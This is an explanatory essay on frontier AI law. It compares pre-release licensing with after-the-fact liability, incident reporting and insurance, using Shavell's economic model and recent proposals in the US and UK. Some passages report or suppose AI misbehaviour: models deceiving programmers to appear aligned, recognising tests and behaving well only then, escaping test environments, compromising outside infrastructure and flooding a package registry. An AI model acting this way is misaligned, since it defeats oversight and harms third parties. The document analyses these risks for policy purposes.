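# Licensing before release or liability and incident reporting afterwards: the design of frontier AI law

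## Acting before release or after harm: the two approaches

Frontier AI law is the body of statutes, regulations and court-made rules that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Its central design question is when a government should act. It can act before a developer releases a dangerous model, for instance by requiring a licence or a set of tests. It can also let the developer release the model and act after something goes wrong, through incident reports, lawsuits and insurance claims. Most legal systems combine the two approaches for older hazards such as drugs and toxic waste, and economists have studied the combination for half a century. With AI, people also disagree about whether anyone will be able to learn from the first serious failure.

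Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, define frontier AI as systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) treats as the European name for frontier models. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so legislators usually go by the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Training computation is a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. The Institute for Law & AI expects more efficient algorithms to produce models below California's threshold that outperform today's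 frontier models.

Lawyers and economists call rules that bind before harm *ex ante* and rules that bind afterwards *ex post*. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give safety standards and pollution taxes as examples of ex ante rules and exposure to lawsuits as the main ex post example. The labels describe when a rule binds, but an ex post rule can influence behaviour long before then. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it now, and the economic case for liability depends on that expectation.

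Lawmakers have mostly regulated digital technology ex post. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, describe "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions. They note that since the 1990s legislators have generally made internet companies liable only for actual breaches of law. Kretschmer and colleagues regard the EU's AI Act as a radical departure from that approach, and they propose making liability the main instrument for AI as well.

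### The instruments, from licence to insurance

Seven instruments recur in the proposals and statutes. In rough order of when they take effect:

1. A licence forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a very large model, until an authority permits it.
2. A mandated test obliges the developer to measure what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, before release. Unless the law ties release to the result, a developer can get a bad result and release anyway.
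3. A published safety framework is the developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The state requires the plan, and the developer writes most of its content.
4. A third-party audit sends in an outside body to check whether the developer meets its legal duties or follows its own framework.
5. An incident report informs the state of a dangerous event after it has happened.
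6. Liability obliges the developer to pay for harm by order of a court. Under negligence the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was.
7. Insurance covers those payments, in return for a premium.

The measures near the bottom of the list are harder to classify as acting before or after harm. An insurer pays after harm occurs, but it sets the premium beforehand and can refuse to cover a careless developer. An incident report follows one event and can be used to respond to it or to prevent the next. The state needs to know steadily less in advance further down the list. A licensing authority has to judge a model before anyone has used it in the world, whereas a court can look at what the model did.

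The US federal government has avoided mandatory licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

### One critical try, or many partial failures

The dispute over timing reflects a disagreement about how AI fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of machine intelligence, put one side of it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He argues that developers have to succeed at alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals the ones they intend, on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so intelligent that a misaligned one would kill everybody. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand,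 but beyond that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". Yudkowsky does not think the problem is insoluble. He expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, and he attributes the lethality to the lack of those retries.

*AGI Ruin* makes two further claims that matter for law. The first is that a highly intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so a problem may not appear in the weaker system, or may return after a first patch has suppressed it. The second is that some problems naturally appear late. Yudkowsky's example is a system that changes its outward behaviour in order to look aligned and deceive its programmers. If that problem is at about the median in order of appearance, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after systems have begun to deceive,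 when observations of those systems are least reliable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from the opposite premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to fail as other technologies have, in many partial ways that people notice and correct. They argue that organisations do not give a system consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical ones, so they would find out early if it took instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they call deception an engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection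 too.

Their evidence comes from the history of steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation, which all went through races to the bottom on safety until regulation made companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. They also observe that among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which fell behind largely because it lost its licence. This is good evidence that an industry can learn from accidents, but weaker evidence against acting before release, since Cruise needed a licence to operate and the authorities could take it away.

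Narayanan and Kapoor use four approaches to governing new technology set out by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis and precaution, which are ex ante, and liability and resilience, which are ex post. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that the ex ante approaches suit AI poorly, because nobody can ascertain the risks before deployment. Liability is better in their view, though causation is often uncertain and the fear of lawsuits may chill development. They prefer resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from later harm, through measures such as early-warning systems, duties to report adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that modest evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They oppose going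 further because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones, so controlling release would gain little time while greatly restricting liberty.

If Yudkowsky is right, nobody would be left after the decisive failure to sue or to hear the case. The threat of damages would also give developers little extra reason to be careful beforehand, because they would die in the disaster too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, liability and incident reporting improve with use, because each lawsuit produces evidence and a ruling on what reasonable care requires, and each incident report lets other developers fix the same fault.

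Having only one critical try does not by itself justify licensing. A licensing authority has to rely on tests that its staff can run safely, and Yudkowsky's point about the gap between weak and powerful systems applies to those tests as much as to incidents. He also says that restraint by every leading developer would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Licensing helps in that situation if the authority is willing to refuse a licence for a long time on incomplete evidence and nobody can build the model elsewhere.

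### When a near miss is worth something

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are the only after-the-fact evidence that someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premise can still use. They help only if they come before the catastrophe, resemble it, and are visible to somebody who can act.

Whether minor failures come before serious harm depends on how abruptly dangerous abilities arrive. Models that improve gradually make failed attempts at, say, breaking out of a test environment before they succeed, but there are no such failures if a model goes from harmless to lethal between two versions.

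Yudkowsky doubts most that early problems will resemble the later, dangerous ones. Researchers could try to provoke the dangerous problems early, in a laboratory, and study them. They would have to forecast all the problems that will appear later, or some larger set that includes them, then produce them and find solutions that still hold in the more powerful system. Yudkowsky writes that this "sounds possibly kinda hard". Ordinary accidents are even less likely to resemble the disaster, because nobody has chosen them for that purpose. Even a long record of chatbots giving bad medical advice is little use for understanding a model that hides its abilities during testing.

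Whether incidents come to light depends partly on the law. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to European regulators. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report an incident two months earlier, in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages. The institute also notes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 require physical harm to have already occurred, so they exclude nearly every near miss. It has asked the state to add near misses to the law.

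A dangerous kind of failure gives a usable warning only if all three conditions hold. If each held half the time, independently of the others, one such kind in eight would give a warning. That is too few to rely on reports alone, but enough to justify a duty that takes some of a developer's staff time. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise include adverse-event reporting among the policies they think help however AI develops. The two camps can therefore agree on collecting reports while disagreeing about whether it is safe to wait for them before acting.

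### Four things that decide between liability and regulation

Many of the harms that frontier AI laws address fall between these two cases. After a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, courts would still function and victims could still sue, but that is too much harm to accept as a way of learning. Economists have a developed theory for harms of this kind, and most of it goes back to Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach serves society better.

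The choice between the two approaches depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the company decide how much care to take, which is an advantage if the company understands its own activity better than an official does. Schuett and colleagues assume that this is true of frontier AI: regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They also assume that everyone understands the risks poorly, which weakens the argument for liability because a company cannot act on knowledge it lacks.

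Liability also deters too little when a company cannot pay the full damages. If the harm exceeds everything the company owns, the victims bear the excess, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It can arise without bad faith, and it affects large companies as well as small ones when the possible harm is large enough.

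Liability also weakens when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, lists the usual reasons: the harm is hard to trace to its source, appears only after many years, or is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI harms will probably vary in how easy they are to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where investigators can usually attribute a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what the recommendation algorithms have caused.

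The remaining factor is administrative cost, which favors liability. Courts and lawyers cost money only when somebody has suffered harm, while an inspectorate costs money every year, including years when no harm would have occurred without it.

Shavell thought that these four factors roughly explained existing practice. Someone who cuts down a tree that lands on a neighbour's garage knew the danger best, can probably pay for the damage, and cannot plausibly deny responsibility, so the law relies on liability. Nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to carcinogens differ from this case in nearly every respect, and governments regulate them directly. Frontier AI developers, like the person cutting down the tree, know the most about the risk, but the possible losses are comparable to those from a nuclear accident.

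### The model, with numbers

Shavell turned this reasoning into a short model. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. More care makes an accident less likely, with diminishing returns. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. At the best level of care the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

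A company subject only to liability faces a different sum. Write q for the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident, and w for its assets. It minimises

x + p(x) q min(h, w),

where min(h, w) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. The company behaves as though the accident would do only q min(h, w) of damage. It takes the right amount of care if liability is certain and its assets cover the harm. Otherwise it takes too little. Shavell's formula assumes strict liability, so the shortfall does not come from any doubt about whether the company behaved reasonably.

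Suppose a developer can spend $200 million on a precaution, such as better security or longer testing, that cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), which is five times its price. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for.

| Who decides | Loss taken into account | Value of the precaution | Worth $200 million? |
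|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Developer with $15 billion in assets, certain to be liable | $15 billion | $150 million | No |
| Developer able to pay in full, liable one time in ten | $10 billion | $100 million | No |
| Developer with $15 billion in assets, liable one time in ten | $1.5 billion | $15 million | No |

All three developers decline the precaution because it would cost each of them more than it would save. It pays for itself only once q min(h, w) reaches $20 billion. A developer certain to be liable needs at least that much in assets, and one with unlimited assets needs to face at least a one-in-five chance of liability. A larger catastrophe would not change the decision of the developer with $15 billion in assets. If the harm were $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society but still only $150 million to that developer.

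The leading AI companies are worth much more than $15 billion, but w is the amount a court can collect after the disaster. Much of an AI company's value lies in its expected future earnings, which may disappear if its own model causes a catastrophe.

Courts could make up for missed lawsuits by awarding more than the harm in the cases they do decide. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows that the right award in such a model is the harm, h, divided by the probability that the developer is held liable, q. If the developer is held liable one time in ten, the award for a $100 billion harm is $1 trillion. Awards increased in this way soon exceed the developer's assets, which again limit what it can pay.

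### The regulator's error

A legal duty to take the precaution avoids these problems, because the developer must spend the $200 million regardless of its assets or its chances in court. But whoever imposes the duty has to know that the precaution is worth requiring.

Suppose that ten developers each have a model ready for release, that the precaution would cut the risk as described for only one of them, and that the regulator cannot tell which. Requiring the precaution for all ten models costs $2 billion and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $1 billion. Requiring it for none leaves the $1 billion of expected harm in place. The benefits of a blanket rule exceed its costs only if the precaution helps more than two models in ten. If the regulator could identify the right model, society would gain $800 million, which is the $1 billion of prevented harm less the $200 million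 cost of one precaution. A perfectly reliable test would therefore be worth up to $80 million for each of the ten models. This is the economic argument for mandated tests, and it depends on how well the tests identify the models that need the precaution.

Shavell's model contains a general version of the error. A regulator who cannot observe each company's potential for harm has to set one standard for all, and the best single standard is the level of care suited to a company of average risk. Companies with below-average risk then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risk spend too little. The underspending matters more for catastrophes, because an average standard falls furthest short for the most dangerous AI models.

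Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something that companies do not. If companies underestimate a danger common to all of them, liability deters them too little, because they discount a harm that they have already judged too small. The regulator can correct the misjudgement by setting a standard. A government agency with classified knowledge of how attackers operate might have this advantage over AI developers, but an agency that depends on the developers for everything it knows would not.

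### Substitutes or complements

The two approaches can be used together. As Kolstad and colleagues noted, American drug manufacturers must carry out specified tests before they may sell a drug, and they face strict product liability afterwards. Economists long treated the approaches as substitutes and favored whichever cost less to run.

One reason Shavell gave for using both is that a minimum standard binds companies that liability barely affects, while the threat of damages pushes companies that know they are dangerous to exceed the minimum. Because liability already induces some care, the standard can be lower than it would be alone, so harmless companies waste less money meeting it. In Shavell's numerical example, the potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims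 sue 90% of the time, liability alone beats regulation alone, and the best combination lowers the standard to $70. With $70,000 in assets and lawsuits 65% of the time, the best combined standard is $76. With $60,000 in assets and lawsuits 50% of the time, liability is too weak to add anything, so the best standard returns to $86.12 and regulation alone does as well as the combination.

Schmitz objected that this result depends on courts repeating the same mistake. If courts scaled up damages to account for lawsuits that are never brought, and all companies had the same wealth, one instrument alone would always do at least as well as both together. But Schmitz found that using both can be better when wealth differs, because the standard governs the companies that could not pay damages and liability governs those that could. Wealth does differ in AI development, where start-ups work alongside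 some of the richest companies in the world. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both, which is relevant to catastrophes. When money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They set aside bankruptcy and missed lawsuits and looked at negligence, where a company avoids payment if a court finds that it took enough care. Before an accident, the company can only guess how much care the court will require. Taking more care makes an accident less likely or less costly, and it also reduces the chance that a court finds the company negligent. A company that is nearly certain of the standard spends slightly too much on care, because a little extra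 protects it from paying for the whole accident. A company that has hardly any idea of the standard spends too little, because extra care barely changes its prospects in court. The 1987 working paper version gives car accidents as an example of settled standards and genetic engineering as an example of unsettled ones.

The running example shows the mechanism if the precaution now costs $800 million, still less than the $1 billion it is worth. The developer can pay in full and victims are sure to sue. Standards of care for AI are so vague that the developer expects to lose in court 55% of the time without the precaution and 50% of the time with it. Its expected damages are $1.1 billion without the precaution (55% of 2% of $100 billion) and $500 million with it (50% of 1% of $100 billion). The developer doesn't take the precaution because it would cost $800 million and reduce expected damages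 by only $600 million.

Now suppose the legislature sets a minimum standard at exactly the level of care the developer already takes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson assume the developer will then conclude that a court will always demand more than the legal minimum. Its chance of losing rises to 100% without the precaution and to about 91% with it (50 divided by 55). Expected damages are now $2 billion without the precaution and $910 million with it. The precaution saves $1.09 billion, so the developer buys it. The standard has produced the right level of care without requiring the precaution, which is why they recommend setting a standard below the social optimum when negligence law also applies.

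The result depends heavily on how courts treat compliance. Kolstad and his colleagues wrote that no court of their day accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence. If a statute made it one, the developer in the example could do no more than meet the standard, however low it was, without fear of damages. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the original proof also needs a mild additional premise. Schmitz raised a more basic objection. In this model, a regulator who knows the right level of care could require it, so the model does not explain why society needs liability. The explanation has to come from Shavell's side of the theory, where the regulator does not know the right level of care.

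With those reservations, Kolstad and colleagues find that a minimum standard complements negligence liability in three situations: when companies are very unsure what courts will demand, when they expect courts to demand too little, or when the last increment of care is expensive. The first situation describes frontier AI at present. Where companies already take too much care for fear of the courts, adding a standard increases the waste. Where no lawsuit could succeed, they conclude that regulation should be used alone. They thought this might happen with a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but suspected to be catastrophic. The standard must then be set at the full social optimum, because the threat of liability won't lead companies to take more care than it requires.

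## Proposals to license frontier models

Licensing is the strictest kind of minimum standard. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for licensing AI, calls it approval regulation and says the regulator must base its approval on experiments that show the product is safe. The United States already regulates new drugs and new types of aircraft this way, and advocates of AI licensing borrow from both systems.

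### Precedents in drugs and aviation

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of the drug sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the remaining 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. It strengthened the law in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rejected the American application before anyone established the danger, and the country had only 17 cases.

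*Certified Safe* presents this history as a reason to license AI, and Kelsey's refusal is good evidence that an official can prevent a disaster without proof that one is coming. But Kelsey could refuse only because an earlier disaster had led Congress to give officials that power. The country could learn from the 1937 deaths because it survived them and because inspectors could collect the remaining bottles. Inspectors could not collect a model that people around the world have downloaded, and nobody would survive to learn from a failure on Yudkowsky's first critical try.

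*Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft before airlines may fly it. Two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes foreign airlines, so it omits the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 aboard two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified. Aviation's requirements are based on decades of crash investigations, and AI has no such record to draw on.

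### The proposals of 2023

The AI industry brought the idea of licensing into American politics. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law in which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* also lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND as public supporters of approval regulation.

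Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the fullest early argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access, and capabilities spread quickly to other developers. A check at release would miss much of this, so they also wanted oversight during development and after deployment.

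"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes a plan in three parts, and licensing appears only in the last. First, experts from industry, government and elsewhere write safety standards and keep revising them. Second, developers register and report what they are building, so that the government knows whom to watch. Third, an authority with power to punish violations could make developers comply, or developers could need a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. The order matters because an authority needs standards to judge a model against, and without registration it may not know that the model exists.

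Anderljung and colleagues also proposed initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and would bring in outside experts. They would use the results to decide whether and how to deploy the model, and repeat the assessment when new information arrives. For later models, Anderljung and colleagues suggested assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

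### From application to withdrawal

A licensing law has to identify the models it covers before they exist, so coverage usually depends on training computation, which a developer can estimate in advance. *Certified Safe* would cover every model whose planned training computation exceeds a high threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues would start in a similar way. Their definition of a frontier model includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because most of the precautions have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has them. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a statute.

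Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the developer applies for a training authorisation before training begins. It describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's capabilities will grow, and shows that it has taken the safety and security measures agreed with the regulator. If the regulator accepts the application, it issues the authorisation. The scheme requires security measures this early because someone could steal a model during training, before any check at release.

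The regulator then monitors the training run. During the run, the regulator and the developer draw up a certification basis, a list of specific requirements for legal deployment. The regulator sets the requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. One requirement might be that the model gives a non-expert no significant help in making a biological weapon. The developer could test this with a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task, half with the model and half without. *Certified Safe* also recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training to find out how predictable the model's progress is.

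After training, the regulator checks the results of the experiments against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out the conditions for deploying the model and instructions for keeping it safe and secure afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted deployment to no deployment, and expect many models to fall in between, with extra safeguards.

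Lawmakers must also decide how much proof is enough and who has to provide it. Suppose releasing a model is worth $1 billion to society and the possible catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. Release is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If the evidence only narrows that chance to between 0.1% and 5%, nobody can prove whether release is worthwhile, so whoever carries the burden of proof loses. Approval regulation puts that burden on the developer. ControlAI, a campaign group, would apply the same rule to development as well as deployment, so nobody could build a system without a robust safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under ControlAI's plan, a new AI Security Board would define the thresholds.

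The authority can also withdraw a licence. Users and other developers find ways to make a model more capable after its release, so a model that deserved approval at first may not deserve it later. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the authority can order the developer to switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawing the licence stops that developer from distributing the model further but leaves every existing copy working. Permission to publish weights is therefore permanent in practice, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before granting it.

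### Licences to train, to release and to operate

People who favour "licensing AI" may have quite different rules in mind, depending on what the licence permits.

| Licence | What the developer may not do without it | What the authority judges | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Begin a training run above the threshold | Forecasts, plans and security | Capabilities that nobody forecast |
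| To release | Sell the model or publish its weights | Test results for the finished model | Theft, and use inside the company before release |
| For the company | Develop frontier models at all | Staff, procedures and past conduct | A dangerous model from a careful company |

*Certified Safe* combines a licence to train with a licence to release. The authority knows least when it decides whether to allow training, with only the developer's forecasts as evidence. Refusing permission at that stage also prevents the most harm, because an untrained model cannot escape or be stolen. A company licence carries the heaviest sanction, since revoking it stops all the company's frontier work at once, much as losing its licence held back the self-driving company Cruise. Officials may be reluctant to use so severe a sanction.

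Where developers are based also affects the choice between licensing training and licensing release. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British licence to train would bind few of these firms. A licence to release could govern who sells a model in Britain, but it would do little about weights that a foreign developer has put online.

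### Newer proposals in Washington, London and California

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which differs from their earlier framework. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the US Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to hand over information, but their models would not have to pass the evaluation, so the bill makes testing a condition of deployment without amounting to approval regulation. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, so Congress could use the programme to learn which tests work before deciding whether to require a pass.

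Britain has no legislation specific to frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that this arrangement guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including no requirement for safety evidence before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases.

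The committee made recommendations on all ten. It also called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It put missing definitions of acceptable risk at the top of its list and said the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. Any licence depends on that decision, because an authority cannot apply a threshold that nobody has set.

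Twelve days after the report appeared, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and use for good. None requires a developer to obtain permission before release. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), verification would mean independent experts checking how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that the principles echoed its report.

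California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, went further in the same month. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes a plan for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, with a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. A shutdown power lets a developer proceed until the state objects, whereas a licence makes it wait for the state's approval. The difference is greatest when the state is unsure about a model, because a shutdown power leaves the model in use while a licence requirement keeps it from being released.

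### Nobody agrees on a test of safety

Approval regulation depends on experiments whose science is still young. Schuett and colleagues assume that many safety practices for frontier AI are at an early stage, and warn that detailed rules may quickly become outdated and encourage developers to treat compliance as a formality. Two of the five main difficulties listed in *Certified Safe* are how to write requirements that are both specific and complete, and how to devise experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

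Such experiments can require millions of attempts. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to provoke a dangerous response and see none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need about three million attempts without a dangerous response. A popular model may receive that many requests in a short time. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. More tests would not expose a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

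Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and turning the principles into specific rules as knowledge improves. They think a regulator is better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed instructions. This approach suits supervision better than licensing, however, because a developer that needs approval before release wants to know what approval requires, and a broad principle leaves the regulator wide discretion to decide.

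The lack of a good test also counts against releasing the model. If the authority cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer probably cannot either, yet someone still has to decide whether to release it. Releasing it and learning from the results makes sense when the worst outcome is a bad product, but the risk of irreversible harm favours waiting if better tests are likely to be developed in the meantime, and only then. *Certified Safe* therefore treats developing better evaluation methods as urgent in the years before any licensing law takes effect.

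### Capture and entrenchment

Critics also suspect that licensing would serve the companies that already lead. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Its title refers to the risk that a rule, like an AI system, can end up serving a goal its makers did not intend. According to SCL, a society for technology law, a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The committee feared that a few technology firms could rapidly consolidate their control.

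Licensing can entrench established developers even without corruption, because a review costs about the same whatever the size of the applicant. If a review cost $10 million, it would add 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, roughly what a leading model cost in 2024, but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. A high computation threshold would exempt the smallest companies, but not a challenger that has just raised enough money to cross it.

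The early support from chief executives is weak evidence either way, because a company that wants to keep rivals out would back licensing, and so would one that sincerely fears a careless rival. Anderljung and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper states that its authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. Industry influence is also a problem for the alternatives, especially safety frameworks that developers write themselves. A licensing authority at least has the power to disagree with developers, and the law can require it to publish its reasons.

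### Whether the state can judge a model

The value of a licence depends on the competence of the officials who grant it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* observes that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise in AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that no single body coordinates the regulators that deal with AI harms. A regulator without expertise tends to rely on what the applicant says about its own model, and the licence then gives the model an official endorsement it has not earned.

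The AI Security Institute shows that a government can build this kind of expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes it as an internationally recognised centre for testing, and attributes its work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. But the institute lacks legal power. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company that cooperates voluntarily can withhold a document and still release its model, whereas a licence applicant that did so would risk refusal. Licensing would therefore give officials some of the information they now lack.

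Turning the institute into a licensing authority would also have drawbacks. Developers may speak less freely to people who can refuse them a licence, and inspectors who leave for the industry take their knowledge of the process with them. *Certified Safe* recommends strict information and personnel security at the regulator, partly to keep one developer's secrets from its competitors. But there would be few applicants, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. A government would need enough experts to review perhaps a few dozen models a year, which is far less work than inspecting every business that uses AI.

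### Models that never leave the company

A licence to release does not cover a model the developer keeps for itself. The developer can still use it to write software, run research or design its successor, and someone could still steal it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment as the first of its five challenges. The problem has since become more pressing. Newsroom America reports dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

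A training licence closes part of this gap, because the authority learns of the model before it is trained and can attach conditions to its use inside the company. But the authority cannot forbid internal use altogether, since the evidence for a release licence comes from running the model. The tests therefore need rules, such as how isolated the computers must be and who may give the model access to the internet. Newsom's plan includes verified protocols for containing risk and a power to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says British law has a gap on internal deployment, training and containment.

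Officials would still have to find out when a company broke these rules, and internal use leaves few traces outside it. To detect violations, *Certified Safe* relies on research into tracking large-scale computation and on stronger protection for whistleblowers, neither of which is complete. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run, but they reveal less about what a company's staff ask a finished model to do.

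### Months of review, weeks between models

The FDA is one example of how long approval can take. The 1938 law gave it 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and the 1962 amendments extended the period to 180 days. Frontier developers may work much faster. A developer that released four models in seven weeks would, at that rate, release about five during a 60-day review and about fifteen during a 180-day review, so it might no longer want to sell a model by the time officials approved it.

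Licensing need not add all of that time. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer settle the requirements and plan the experiments during training, so only the experiments and the final check remain afterwards. An authority could also license a generation of models together and give close variants a short review if the developer shows how little has changed. Anderljung and colleagues advise avoiding large jumps in capability, which fits this arrangement because smaller steps mean more models to review but less to examine in each. Short reviews would fail if a seemingly minor variant had a dangerous new ability, the kind of surprise that Anderljung and colleagues give as a reason to regulate.

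People who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe see some delay as a benefit. But delay also means that patients wait longer for a useful medical tool, and defenders wait longer for a model that finds flaws in their software. Officials may give these losses too little weight, because the public notices a disaster that follows an approval more readily than a benefit lost to a refusal.

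A deadline can limit the delay, but legislators then have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 US drug law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA had not objected in time. Under the same rule for AI, an understaffed regulator would approve models by default, including some that nobody had examined. If the law required explicit approval instead, understaffing would keep safe models off the market until the regulator could review them.

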